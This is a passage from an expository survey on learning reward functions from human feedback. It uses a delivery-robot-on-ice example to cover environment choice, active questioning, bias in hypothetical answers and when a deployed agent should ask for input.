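Asking in a new environment doesn't always let the robot learn weights it couldn't learn at home. Suppose it records each route as minutes, metres of lawn, metres of wet ground and metres of ice, in that order. In its home district the lawns are always wet, nothing else is, and there is no ice, so every difference between two routes has the form (m, x, x, 0). A second district with bigger lawns but otherwise the same allows only differences of that form. The robot may learn faster there because the differences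 are larger, but it still learns only the sum of the lawn and wet-ground weights. In a third district, a fountain wets the pavement around it, so two routes can differ by (0, 0, 5, 0). Asking about those routes lets the robot learn the two weights separately. The ice weight stays unknown until the robot asks somewhere that has ice.

Larian and colleagues prove the general rule. For each environment, take the feature differences between all pairs of possible trajectories, and let V be the set of all vectors formed by adding and scaling them. If the second environment has a difference outside the first one's V, feedback there can rule out some reward that even unlimited feedback in the first would not. In the example, the home district covers two independent directions, the fountain adds a third and winter adds the fourth.

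So the robot doesn't have to ask its questions in the environment where it will work. If people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, the robot can learn the reward difference between any two routes in a question from enough answers, and if the reward is linear, it can add and scale these differences. The winter choice between routes A and B involves 2 minutes and 4 metres of ice. The robot could work out the better route from questions about a one-metre strip of ice in the depot's yard, if every metre of ice bothers the customer equally.

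Counting directions ignores the size of the differences, so 10 centimetres of ice count as much as 10 metres. The rank condition for experts in two environments has the same weakness. A designer should therefore look for environments that produce large differences in the missing directions.

### If the agent can set any task

How much the agent can learn depends on who supplies the environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) compares two extremes. In its setting, a person has one fixed reward, such as a concern for safety, that applies to every task, and each task adds a known reward. The agent learns from demonstrations of the best behaviour for the sum of the two rewards.

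At one extreme, the agent chooses the tasks. It can then estimate each unknown reward by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose the customer would accept between 0 and 8 extra minutes to avoid a metre of ice. The robot sets a task in which crossing the ice earns a credit of 4 minutes, and watches whether the customer steers across. If the customer goes around, avoiding the ice must be worth at least 4 minutes to them, and the next credit is 6. After seven demonstrations, the range has shrunk from 8 minutes to less than 4 seconds. One demonstration can test every state at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states.

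At the other extreme, the tasks arrive in any order, possibly the worst one. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the agent's loses more than a tolerance ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains every reward still possible and acts on the reward at its centre. Each correction cuts the ellipsoid through the centre, and the agent then draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the remaining half. With d unknown weights between −1 and 1, Amin and colleagues prove that the agent makes at most

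2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

mistakes. For three weights and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 100.

This limit doesn't determine when the mistakes happen. If the first thousand tasks are summer deliveries, the robot may soon stop making mistakes while still knowing nothing about ice, then make one on the first winter morning. The agent has identified the reward only when no possible task could make it err, and it can't ensure this if somebody else picks the tasks.

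Amin and colleagues also studied a case in between, where the environment is fixed but the agent can choose the credits. If every option in the environment has the same total in some direction, the agent may never learn the reward in that direction. They define a diversity score, which measures how much the options vary in the direction where they vary least. The guaranteed error is inversely proportional to this score. A summer district has a score of zero because of the ice, so it has no guarantee.

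### Better questions in the same place

Sometimes the environment already contains the missing contrast, but the earlier questions didn't show it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who wants a program to book her flights. She dislikes layovers and overnight flights, but the reward she writes includes only price and layovers. Her program still picks the right flight from the training list, a nonstop one for $7, so she doesn't notice the omission. On another list it books a cheap overnight flight.

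Ordinary inverse reward design learns from Alice's reward only that the $7 flight is the best on the list. In the active version, Alice chooses between two rewards that both ignore layovers, so one picks a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but choosing the $8 one shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. The program selects such questions by information gain.

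In simulations with 20 features, as few as five questions using small sets of candidate rewards, even randomly chosen ones, led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. But all the questions concerned one training environment, and Mindermann and colleagues note that the method can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent there. If Alice's list had contained no overnight flights, no choice of rewards could have revealed her dislike of them. They suggest designing environments to address this.

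*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended the method to batches of environments. The agent picks one set of candidate rewards, and the person says which reward works best in each environment of the batch. In a 12-by-12 grid world with simulated answers, the agent asked about five environments at a time. It needed 30 answers to find the exact reward when it kept the same five environments for five questions, but only 15 when it switched to five new ones after every question. The single-environment method came close after about 50 questions but never found the exact reward.

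In another experiment, Liampas held some features at zero in the early batches and let more of them vary in each later batch. The agent needed about 40 answers to reach optimal behaviour, only slightly more than when every feature varied from the start. This is like the ice problem when winter arrives, and it shows that an agent can catch up once the feature varies. Liampas describes the result as adapting to unforeseen features, but the reward had a weight for each of them from the beginning, so whoever designed it had foreseen them.

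### Selecting environments before questions

If a designer has many environments but can ask only a few questions, the agent needs a way to choose among them. Larian and colleagues' algorithm does this in two stages. It first lists every distinct feature difference that feedback in the available environments could provide, then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most differences not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. In the second stage, it picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

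The experiment used 50 generated environments in each of two small grid domains, with ten held out for testing. With the same number of questions, the algorithm's rewards had zero regret in the held-out environments of one domain and almost none in the other, while randomly chosen feedback left substantially more. The random method used at least as many environments as the algorithm. For comparisons in the first domain, it used 7.2 on average and the algorithm used 6.3. But the random feedback covered only a small part of the list of differences, and the algorithm covered all of it. Because the random method chose both environments and questions at random, the experiment doesn't show how much the algorithm's choice of environments contributed.

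Larian and colleagues' algorithm is meant for a teacher who knows the true reward and wants to convey it with little effort. A robot that is still learning doesn't know the reward, but it could use the algorithm's first stage for preference questions, because the differences an environment allows depend only on its features and dynamics.

Their results also help explain why several methods for choosing environments use demonstrations. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most when there were only five pieces of feedback, because each one implies that the demonstrated behaviour is better than all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, because they can also rank two bad options.

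### Choosing where the expert should demonstrate

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address the learner's side of the problem and prove how fast the learner can improve. The learner has a fixed list of dynamics, such as different road conditions in a driving simulator. In each round it picks one, and an expert demonstrates the task there. The expert has the same linear reward throughout and acts optimally apart from a known preference for varied behaviour.

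1. In a warm-up phase, the learner goes through the list in turn and watches the expert under each set of dynamics.
2. It estimates the weights by looking for those under which the expert's observed behaviour comes closest to optimal. For each demonstration, it ignores the directions that the dynamics in question can't reveal, so that chance variation doesn't shift the estimate there.
3. For every set of dynamics P on the list, it computes an information matrix H_P, which measures how much the best policy would change if the weights changed slightly in each direction. If the policy wouldn't change at all, demonstrations under P reveal nothing about that direction.
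4. It adds up the information matrices from all the rounds so far to get H, and compares each H_P with this total. The score of P is the largest ratio of new to existing information in any direction, and the learner picks the P with the highest score.
5. It watches the expert under P, updates the estimate and returns to step 3.

Suppose one summer demonstration gives one unit of information about lawns and none about ice, and one winter demonstration gives the reverse. After ten summer demonstrations and one winter demonstration, summer has a score of 1/10 and winter a score of 1. The learner requests winter demonstrations until it has as much information about ice as about lawns.

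The same score also bounds the harm the learned reward can do. Villin and colleagues prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the loss under P is with high probability at most the score of P times a factor that is the same for every P. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration where its current reward could do worst.

After n rounds, the loss under any dynamics on the list is at most proportional to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. A longer list requires a longer warm-up but doesn't slow the rate after that. If the learner instead kept cycling through the list, the analysis would guarantee only a bound on the loss that grows with the length of the list, because one informative entry might be hidden among many redundant ones.

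For dynamics that aren't on the list, the guarantee has two parts:

loss = (a term that shrinks like 1/n) + (a constant) · g(P) · B².

B is a limit on the size of the weights, and g(P) measures how much the best policy under P depends on directions that no entry on the list reveals. The second term doesn't contain n, so more demonstrations wouldn't reduce it. If every entry on the list is a summer district, for example, g is positive for an icy one, and the designer has to extend the list to reduce it.

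Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and 10 sets of dynamics, using one simulated demonstration per round. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics (multiplied by 100 here). When the ten sets differed from each other by similar amounts, the loss was 2.93 with the method and 3.15 with taking turns, so choosing made little difference. When some were near-duplicates and others were unusual, the losses were 13.63 and 19.59. The method's warm-up used a third of the demonstrations, and a version without it did best in both cases, at 2.86 and 12.63, although the proofs don't cover that version.

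In a second test with 100 small mazes, the version without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal and the expert wanders at random, the learner can infer that no reachable square is better than another. The locked gate was informative for a similar reason.

These results are about demonstrations, and their guarantees don't carry over to preference queries, but the selection rule could be adapted. An answer to a query with feature difference δ provides information β²p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where p is the probability of one of the answers. A learner could use this in place of H_P to compare questions from different environments on the same scale.

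### Designing the environment

The remaining methods search a very large number of possible environments for a useful one, usually in a simulator. In current practice, an engineer writes a reward that looks right in a few test scenarios, then revises it after coming across a scenario where it fails. The method in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) looks for those scenarios early. Like inverse reward design, it treats each written reward as evidence about the true one. It then samples candidate environments, estimates how much the engineer's next revision would reveal in each, and proposes the one with the largest information gain.

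In tests on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, with a reward made of six features, the method for proposing scenes beat both random choice and picking the most difficult scenes, meaning those where other cars and traffic cones were closest. Crowded scenes often repeated problems the engineer had already fixed, whereas one of the proposed scenes was a fairly empty road with two other cars, on which the current reward led to a crash.

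They also ran a study in which 14 robotics experts from their own institution designed rewards over four rounds. The researchers had no known true reward to compare with, so they counted violations such as collisions and leaving the road. The proposed environments led to the fewest violations in the deployment set. In some of the scenes that the experts rated worst, the car broke none of the rules but, for example, only just missed another car, so a search for rule violations would have overlooked these scenes.

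*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) applies the idea to demonstrations. By Villin and colleagues' account, the method looks for dynamics under which the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst, and the expert then gives demonstrations under those dynamics. The learned rewards transferred better than those learned from randomly chosen environments, but the method has no guarantee of the kind described above. In the test on random problems, it scored 3.32 on the evenly varied set, slightly worse than taking turns, and 16.52 on the uneven set, better than taking turns but worse than the newer method.

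Tung and colleagues' method, CRED, designs environments for preference questions. An outer search proposes an environment, such as a map with a particular terrain layout. An inner search looks for the best question there. It draws candidate weights from the posterior, keeps a set that differ strongly from each other, computes the best route for each and calculates the information gain of every pair of routes. The outer search uses the result to decide which map to try next. After a fixed number of tries, the robot asks the best question found on any map.

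If the maps can include ice, this search should find the ice without a forecast of winter. Once the robot knows the lawn weight well, another question about lawns has an information gain close to zero, while the gain from a question about ice hasn't dropped. Unlike Ellis and colleagues' rule, CRED doesn't consider where the robot will work.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users, whom they gave very different weights. In GridWorld, a 15-by-15 grid with four kinds of terrain, they used one map as the home environment and three others for the tests. In the second domain, the street-map task, some test distances far exceeded those in training. The table shows the average reward the robot lost on the test maps compared with a robot that knew the true weights.

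| How the robot produced its questions | Loss in GridWorld | Loss on street maps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random routes, home map | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Routes for the average weights with some random moves, home map | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| Routes for the average weights with some random moves, designed maps | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Routes for varied candidate weights, home map | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| Routes for varied candidate weights, designed maps (CRED) | 0.70% | 0.01% |

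CRED had the smallest loss in both domains and converged within 15 questions, compared with about 25 for random routes. The other rows show that designing maps isn't enough. When the robot planned its routes for the average weights, designed maps reduced the loss in GridWorld but increased it on the street maps. This is probably because both routes in a question are then planned for the same weights and differ only through random moves, so even a well-chosen map doesn't show how the routes preferred by two plausible customers would differ. Varying the candidate weights alone didn't help either, perhaps because different weights often lead to the same route on a fixed map.

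The individual numbers are uncertain because every standard deviation in the table's data is larger than the corresponding average. CRED's advantage over all the alternatives was statistically significant only in GridWorld.

### Features that nobody thought to vary

All these methods start from known features or states, and most assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, though Mindermann and colleagues also recovered rewards with interactions between features. The tests used grids of at most 15 by 15 squares, maps with a few streets, or a simplified motorway. Apart from He and Dragan's experts, programs answered the questions, so the results don't show whether people can judge an invented environment as reliably as a familiar one.

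The search can still miss a feature that the robot measures if no available environment varies it. CRED's GridWorld maps consist of brick, gravel, sand and grass, so the search could never produce a map with ice. Larian and colleagues' algorithm covers every difference that its environments can provide, but if those were all summer districts, it would report complete coverage while the ice weight was still unknown. He and Dragan say that their method works best when the development environments include every situation that will arise in deployment.

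The designer can detect this gap fairly easily by collecting the feature differences from all the environments and checking which weights, or combinations of weights, they leave undetermined. If ice is on the list of features but never differs between routes, the designer will see this before anyone answers a question.

The check can't reveal a feature that isn't on the list. Suppose the customer doesn't mind gravel but hates the noise that the robot's hard wheels make on it, and the robot doesn't measure noise. The customer will give clear, consistent answers about a designed map with gravel, and the robot will learn a gravel weight of, say, −1. Its remaining uncertainty about gravel is then small, so it stops asking. If the customer later fits silent rubber tyres, the robot will still take a detour of up to 10 minutes to avoid 10 metres of gravel. Preventing this would have required varying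 the wheels rather than the terrain, because every gravel path was noisy with the hard wheels.

Searching by information gain will not lead to such a feature either. The gain measures uncertainty about the listed weights, so an environment that varies only the noise has an expected gain of zero. Efficient selection may even make it harder to discover the feature by accident, because it concentrates the questions on a few environments.

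The person answering may notice something the robot can't measure. He and Dragan's method lets the engineer add a feature after watching the car in a proposed environment. The software then measures the new feature in all the earlier environments and recomputes the posterior from every reward the engineer has written so far. If the feature never varied in those environments, only the prior informs its weight at first. But the search now accounts for uncertainty about that weight and can look for environments in which the feature varies.

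## Can people judge situations they have never met?

If a designer adds ice to the maps that CRED searches, the robot can ask about it in July, which solves the mathematical problem. But the customer has never seen the robot on ice and has to imagine it. Answers about future environments help only if people can tell how they would feel about them.

Using imagined situations is also safer, because an agent that learns only from experience has to do something dangerous, such as driving off a cliff, before it can learn that people don't want it to.

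### Generating situations to ask about

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed ReQueST, an algorithm that asks users about behaviour that never happened. The software first records random behaviour in the training environment and uses it to train a generative model, which can produce new trajectories and estimate how likely each one is. The software then searches for trajectories worth asking about, and the user labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels. The search and labelling repeat until the user is satisfied with the predictions. An agent then plans with the learned reward.

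The search looks for the trajectory ξ that maximises

J(ξ) + λ log p(ξ),

where p(ξ) is the generative model's estimate of how likely the trajectory is, and J is one of four acquisition functions. One favours trajectories on which the networks disagree. Another favours high predicted reward, so that the user can correct behaviour that the reward overrates. A third favours low predicted reward, which brings more unsafe behaviour into the data, and the last favours trajectories unlike those already labelled. The number λ sets how realistic the result has to be. If it is zero, the user may not understand what the trajectory shows, and if it is large, the search finds only ordinary behaviour.

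In tests with simulated users, ReQueST's learned rewards led to at least twice the final performance of earlier methods when the agent started from new positions. In a navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state and its agent never entered one, while the earlier methods learned to recognise none and their agents failed 75% of the time.

These tests kept the dynamics the same. Winter would be harder, because a generative model trained on summer recordings doesn't include ice. Even if it could produce an icy route, it would assign that route a very low probability. A route that is a millionth as probable under the model as an ordinary one carries an extra penalty of 13.8λ in the search. To get questions about ice, the designer would have to add ice to the recordings or build it into the model.

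*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with people. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena, and in one version it also had to avoid falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after each action. A contractor then watched 500 clips generated by this network and drew a curve for each, showing how good every moment was. A second round used 200 clips that the reward model from the first round had scored very high or very low. The two rounds took ten hours.

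In the version with the edge, the agent ate two of the three apples on average, and the whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining falls happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. Removing the recordings of those mistakes made no significant difference to the agent's safety, so people could warn against falls even if the network had never been shown one.

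But the researchers had told the contractors to give rising scores when the agent approached an apple and negative scores near the edge, so the contractors did not have to decide what they wanted. The experiment shows that people can recognise a danger in an imagined clip when it has been described to them, but it doesn't test whether a customer who watched an imagined clip of the robot crossing ice would know how much they minded.

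### Asking about totals

With a linear reward, the robot can describe each route's feature totals instead of generating a clip. For example, it could ask whether someone would prefer a 12-minute route with no ice or a 10-minute route with 4 metres of ice.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) turns this idea into a method called EARS. Two copies of a language model, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator, discuss what might matter and write a short list of features with a plausible range for each. The software draws random totals from these ranges and, among pairs that differ in at most two features, asks about the pair whose answer is most uncertain.

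Because the totals don't have to come from a real route, each listed feature can vary independently. The robot could ask about wet ground without lawn, or ice in July. Enough answers would constrain how the reward depends on every listed feature, but the method can't help with features the language model failed to list.

The researchers tested EARS on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 real trajectories, on a scale where 1 means the same order as the true reward and −1 means the reverse. In one test, a language model read a description of the goal and answered the questions. For one of the insulin rewards, EARS scored 0.85, while a reward the model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. For one of the traffic rewards, EARS scored lower than the directly written reward.

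In another test, the answers were based on the true reward. It couldn't score a bare list of totals, so the researchers fitted a substitute that ranked the 500 test trajectories as the true reward did. The answers therefore contained information about the test set, which may have made the results look better. No person answered a question in either test. The results show what could be learned from good answers to such questions, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is still unknown whether people can reason about combinations of totals that may be physically impossible.

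### What people say and what they do

Economists have studied a similar problem in surveys that ask what people would pay for something. They use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between the amount people state and the amount they pay when the decision is real. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies and found that people overstated the amount by 21% on average. In 16 of the 115 comparisons, they understated it.

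The bias depended on the product and the form of the question. For everyday goods, the fitted model predicts an overstatement of 9% when researchers ask for an amount directly, and 19% when they infer it from choices between products. For specialty goods, which take a lot of effort to evaluate, the figures are 28% and 40%. The larger bias for choices is a concern for preference queries, which also ask people to choose between alternatives. However, Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies and found that choice experiments reduced the bias. The results may differ because Penn and Hu drew on a wider literature that includes environmental valuation, while Schmidt and Bijmolt covered only private goods and services.

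An error of 21% would rarely change the delivery robot's route. If a customer's ice weight is −3 and the answers suggest −3.63, the robot still takes route B, which has no ice. The overstatement changes the route only for customers whose true weight is between −0.41 and −0.5, and it leaves them worse off by at most 0.35 minutes. But the 21% comes from comparing group averages, so it doesn't show how far off individuals were. Schmidt and Bijmolt also excluded two outliers, including one in which the stated amount was nine times the real one.

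The dangerous error for the robot is the opposite one, where a customer understates how much they would give up to avoid something. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap in hypothetical and real aversive choices* reports that people offered more money to avoid eating unpleasant foods when they would really have to pay or eat than when the choice was hypothetical. A hot-cold empathy gap is the difficulty of predicting, while calm, how strongly one will feel in the moment. Because the hypothetical choice always came before the real one for each food, some of the difference could be an effect of seeing the food again. The experiment concerned food rather than robots, but it is the closest match to a customer who thinks about ice in July.

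*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025) combined ten studies that used people's choices in a survey to predict whether they would accept something such as a treatment, then compared the predictions with what people did later. The predictions were right for 89% of those who accepted but only 52% of those who declined. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 72%. If predictions about ice were equally accurate, the robot would choose the icy route for nearly half of the customers who would refuse it.

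Fitzgerald (2026) argues in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* that even when real and hypothetical choices have similar averages, the effect of changing something can differ between them. For example, customers might accept the robot's suggested route equally often in a survey and in real life, yet care much more about ice and much less about time in real life. Comparing only the acceptance rates would hide this difference, and the robot needs an estimate of how ice affects the choice.

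### Preferences that people construct when asked

So far, we have assumed that the customer has a true ice weight and reports it badly. On another view, people often have no ready answer to an unfamiliar question and construct one when asked. Schläpfer and Fischhoff (2010), in *When are preferences consistent?*, propose that people can give consistent preferences only if the task is familiar or contains cues that can replace familiarity, such as market prices or advice from a trusted source. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) found that adding these two factors substantially improved statistical models of hypothetical bias.

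Schmidt and Bijmolt did not find that people were worse at judging new products, or that trying a product first helped. People may still be worse at judging unfamiliar choices, because buying a new product can be a familiar decision. Someone buying a new kind of kettle has bought things and boiled water before, whereas a customer deciding whether to give up minutes to keep a robot off ice has probably never made that kind of choice.

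Constructed answers can be hard to detect because they may be perfectly consistent. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest this could be why choices between products give more biased results than direct questions. They cite work on coherent arbitrariness, in which people make their first choice more or less at random and then base later ones on it. For example, a customer may happen to accept an icy short cut that saves one minute, and then accept every short cut that saves more. These answers fit a single ice weight very well, but a different first question might have led to a different weight.

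A designer can test whether the starting number affects people's answers by varying it. One group of customers first decides whether avoiding a metre of ice is worth 10 seconds, and another whether it is worth 10 minutes. If the second group ends up with much larger weights, the answers reflect the questions more than any settled feeling about ice. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* claims that a starting number can influence the price people say they would pay but not the price they actually pay.

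### Moral questions

Reddy and colleagues illustrate ReQueST with the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. If one track was always empty during training, every plausible moral view led to the same action. The algorithm would therefore have the user judge a case with people on both tracks, where the views conflict.

The answer to such a question may not carry over to ordinary situations. In trolley problems, people's judgements depend partly on the role of the person who acts. When Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved a problem with the same structure to a more familiar setting, the effect of the role reversed. An agent that learned this effect from the trolley version could get its direction wrong in the familiar one.

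An answer can also be hard to interpret. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of a theory of moral judgement, objects to labelling every decision to act "utilitarian" and every decision not to act "rule-based". People may have other reasons for either choice. If a learner considers only those two moral views, Bayes' rule will make it confident in one of them even when the person holds neither.

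People may also change their minds as they answer. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people whose moral preferences became stable only after they had answered some questions. Choosing questions actively helped when answers contained a little random noise, but it could do worse than not choosing when preferences were very unstable. It also helped only if the learner had a suitable model of how the person made moral decisions. The simulations don't show how common such instability is in real people.

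Active choice can make early mistakes last. Suppose avoiding a metre of ice is worth 3 minutes to a customer, and the robot searches for that value by repeatedly halving a range of 0 to 8 minutes. The customer correctly says that it isn't worth 4 minutes. Asked about 2 minutes, the customer pictures a wet pavement instead of ice and mistakenly says no again, so the robot now searches between 0 and 2. Even if the customer answers every later question correctly, the estimate can only approach 2. A robot that kept choosing amounts at random between 0 and 8 would soon ask about an amount such as 2.5, and the customer's yes would contradict the earlier no.

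### Why a bad answer can be worse than none

In the winter example, suppose the customer's ice weight is −3, but in July they answer every question as if it were −0.2. After enough answers, the robot is almost certain that the icy route A is better than B by 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. It takes A, which is worse than B by 10 under the customer's true weight.

A robot that maximised expected reward would have taken A without asking, so the bad answers did it no extra harm. A cautious robot, which averages over the worst 10% of cases, does worse after asking. With no information about ice, it correctly chose B, but the answers removed the uncertainty that had led it to choose B. If each question compares 4 metres of ice with a detour that the customer finds about equally bad, roughly nine answers are enough to make it switch to A.

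The robot's usual checks will not reveal the error. The posterior is narrow, and the learned reward predicts the customer's other July answers about ice well because they contain the same mistake. Held-out comparisons that include ice can therefore reveal that the robot never asked about ice, but not that the customer answered wrongly.

### Judging what happens next

The robot can also misinterpret a correct answer. The usual model assumes that people compare the total reward in each of the two clips they see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead compare regret, which is how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point.

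The researchers tested both models on 1,812 answers from 50 people, who compared short clips of a delivery van in a grid world. The regret model gave the actual answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for a coin toss. The improvement is small, but rewards learned with the regret model also tended to produce better policies.

The difference between judging by summed reward and judging by regret matters for ice. Suppose one clip shows the first 6 minutes of route A, ending just before the ice, and another shows the first 6 minutes of route B. Neither clip contains ice and both are the same length, so their summed rewards are equal. But A still has 4 minutes and 4 metres of ice to go, worth −16 to a customer whose ice weight is −3, while B has 6 minutes to go, worth −6. If the robot can't turn back, a customer who judges by regret will strongly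 prefer B. A robot that assumes the customer judges by summed reward has to attribute this preference to something else in the clips. If A's clip passes through a park, the robot may conclude that the customer dislikes parks.

Comparing complete routes avoids this problem. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

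The regret model also requires people to know what good behaviour looks like, which is less likely in an unfamiliar setting. Unlike a customer thinking about ice in July, the participants in Knox and colleagues' study were trained before they answered any questions. The researchers explained the costs of each kind of terrain and let participants practise driving the van. They also removed the data of people who misunderstood the task.

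### Can the designer correct for bad answers?

One remedy is to show the customer what would happen. A customer may know exactly what they care about and still understate the ice weight because they are wrong about ice. Suppose they mind only the robot falling over, and avoiding a fall is worth 60 minutes to them. If the chance of a fall is 5% per metre of ice, the correct ice weight is −3, but a customer who thinks the chance is 1 in 300 will answer as if the weight were −0.2.

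A realistic simulation could correct that belief, but one based on summer recordings might show the robot gripping the ice as if it were dry pavement. It would be safer to split the question, so that the customer says how bad a fall would be, which is easier to imagine, and an engineer measures how often the robot falls on ice. This works only if the customer's dislike of ice comes from outcomes that someone has thought to list.

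Repeating the question doesn't correct a consistent error. If each answer gives an estimate that is off by 2.8 plus random noise with variance 1, the mean squared error is

2.8² + 1/n

after n answers. It falls from 8.84 after one answer to 7.85 after a hundred, while the robot becomes far more confident. Repetition is more useful as a test. The designer can ask again in another week, or with a different starting number, and treat a large change as a sign that the customer has no settled view. If preferences become stable only after some practice, the designer can also discard the first few answers.

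The robot could let people answer "I don't know". That answer would leave the robot's uncertainty about ice unchanged, so the cautious robot would still choose B. The robot must not treat it as "about equal", which would imply that the two routes are worth the same and that the ice weight is about −0.5. Knox and colleagues offered both "same" and "can't tell", and left the "can't tell" answers out of their analysis. But the option helps only when people realise that they don't know, and the customer in the example is sure that ice won't bother them.

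A similar method is to ask people how certain they are after they answer. Penn and Hu found that this reduced hypothetical bias in surveys, as did telling people that their answers would have real consequences and warning them about the bias before they answered ("cheap talk"). Their later analysis, *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), found that the warning worked better when the bias was larger. The robot's designer would have to word the warning carefully, because telling people that they usually exaggerate what they would give up could move the customer's answer from −0.2 even closer to zero.

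The last remedy is to change the learner's model of the answers. The simplest way is to lower β for answers about unfamiliar features, which treats them as less consistent. With β = 0.1 instead of 1, each answer carries about a hundredth as much information, so the cautious robot would need roughly 830 answers instead of nine to choose A. But enough answers would still make it choose A, because the model assumes that the errors are independent and will cancel out.

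A better model includes an error that stays the same from one answer to the next:

weight implied by the answers = w_ice + b,

where b is the customer's error in imagining ice. The answers reveal only the sum, as they did for lawn and wet ground. Suppose the prior for b is also N(0,1). Even after unlimited answers that imply −0.2, the robot's distribution for w_ice has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. In the worst 10% of cases, A is then worse than B by 3.4 on average, so the cautious robot stays on B. It would switch to A only if the designer set the standard deviation of b below about 0.18.

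The drawback of this protection is that the robot also discounts accurate answers. Someone whose ice weight really is −0.2 would lose 1.2 minutes on every delivery. To choose a prior for b, the designer could ask some customers about ice in summer and again after they have seen the robot cross it, then measure how much their answers change. For a feature that no customer has encountered, the designer has to guess the prior. One answer from the customer about an icy street in front of them would be more useful than any number of July answers, because it would not contain b.

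## When should a deployed agent stop and ask?

In winter, the delivery robot reaches a fork. Route A takes 10 minutes and crosses 4 metres of ice, while route B takes 12 minutes and has no ice. The robot can message the customer a question about this street with a photograph, so the customer has to imagine much less than for the July questions. But the message interrupts the customer, and the robot has to wait at the fork for a reply.

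The agent should ask when

A deployed agent should stop and ask when the expected gain in reward from asking is greater than the combined penalties for asking and waiting. That gain is the expected reward of the best choice after the answer, minus the expected reward of what the agent would do without asking.

The left-hand side is the value of an answer, as calculated earlier. With the prior N(0,1) for the ice weight, a perfect answer is worth 0.79 minutes per delivery to a robot that maximises expected reward. Suppose the question takes half a minute of the customer's attention and 1.5 minutes of waiting. The question isn't worth asking for a single delivery, but it is worth asking if the robot will use the answer for three or more deliveries this winter.

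The gain from asking depends on what the robot would do without an answer. A cautious robot would take route B. Under its posterior, a perfect answer would save an average of 2.79 minutes over that choice, because the customer may not mind ice. The cautious robot should therefore ask even for one delivery. Asking also reduces the time lost to caution over the winter, since the robot can stop taking the detour if the customer doesn't mind ice.

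### Why novelty and ambiguity are poor triggers

The full calculation needs a posterior and a planner, so designers often use a simpler trigger and have the agent ask when a situation looks unfamiliar or when it is unsure which option is best. The table compares four situations. The wall is next to the customer's door, so every route passes it. In the last two rows, the robot chooses between a 12-minute route on pavement and a 9-minute route that crosses 5 metres of lawn. Its estimate of the lawn weight is −0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the unsettled case, and −2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the settled one.

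| Situation | New to the robot? | Chance that its preferred route is best | Gain per delivery from a perfect answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ice on route A | Yes | 69% | 0.79 minutes |
| Repainted wall by the door | Yes | About 100% | 0 |
| Lawn against time, unsettled | No | 50% | 0.60 minutes |
| Lawn against time, settled | No | About 100% | 0 |

With a novelty trigger, the robot asks about the ice and the wall but not about the lawn, whose weight is still uncertain. With an ambiguity trigger, set to ask when the robot is less than 60% confident which route is better, it asks about the lawn but not about the ice, even though the ice question is more valuable. Raising the threshold to 75% makes it ask about both, but it will then also ask about near ties. If the standard deviation of the lawn weight were 0.02 instead of 0.3, the robot would still be only 50% sure which route was better,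 but a perfect answer would save only 0.04 minutes per delivery.

The wall is an easy case because every route passes it, so its colour cancels when the robot compares routes. If only one route passed the wall, the robot could be as unsure about the paint as about the ice.

A network whose ice weight has decayed to zero will never flag the choice as ambiguous, so novelty is a useful warning that the posterior may be too narrow. The robot can then widen its distribution over the unfamiliar weight and calculate whether to ask. It would ask about the ice but not about the wall by the door.

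### Asking only about what a plan would change

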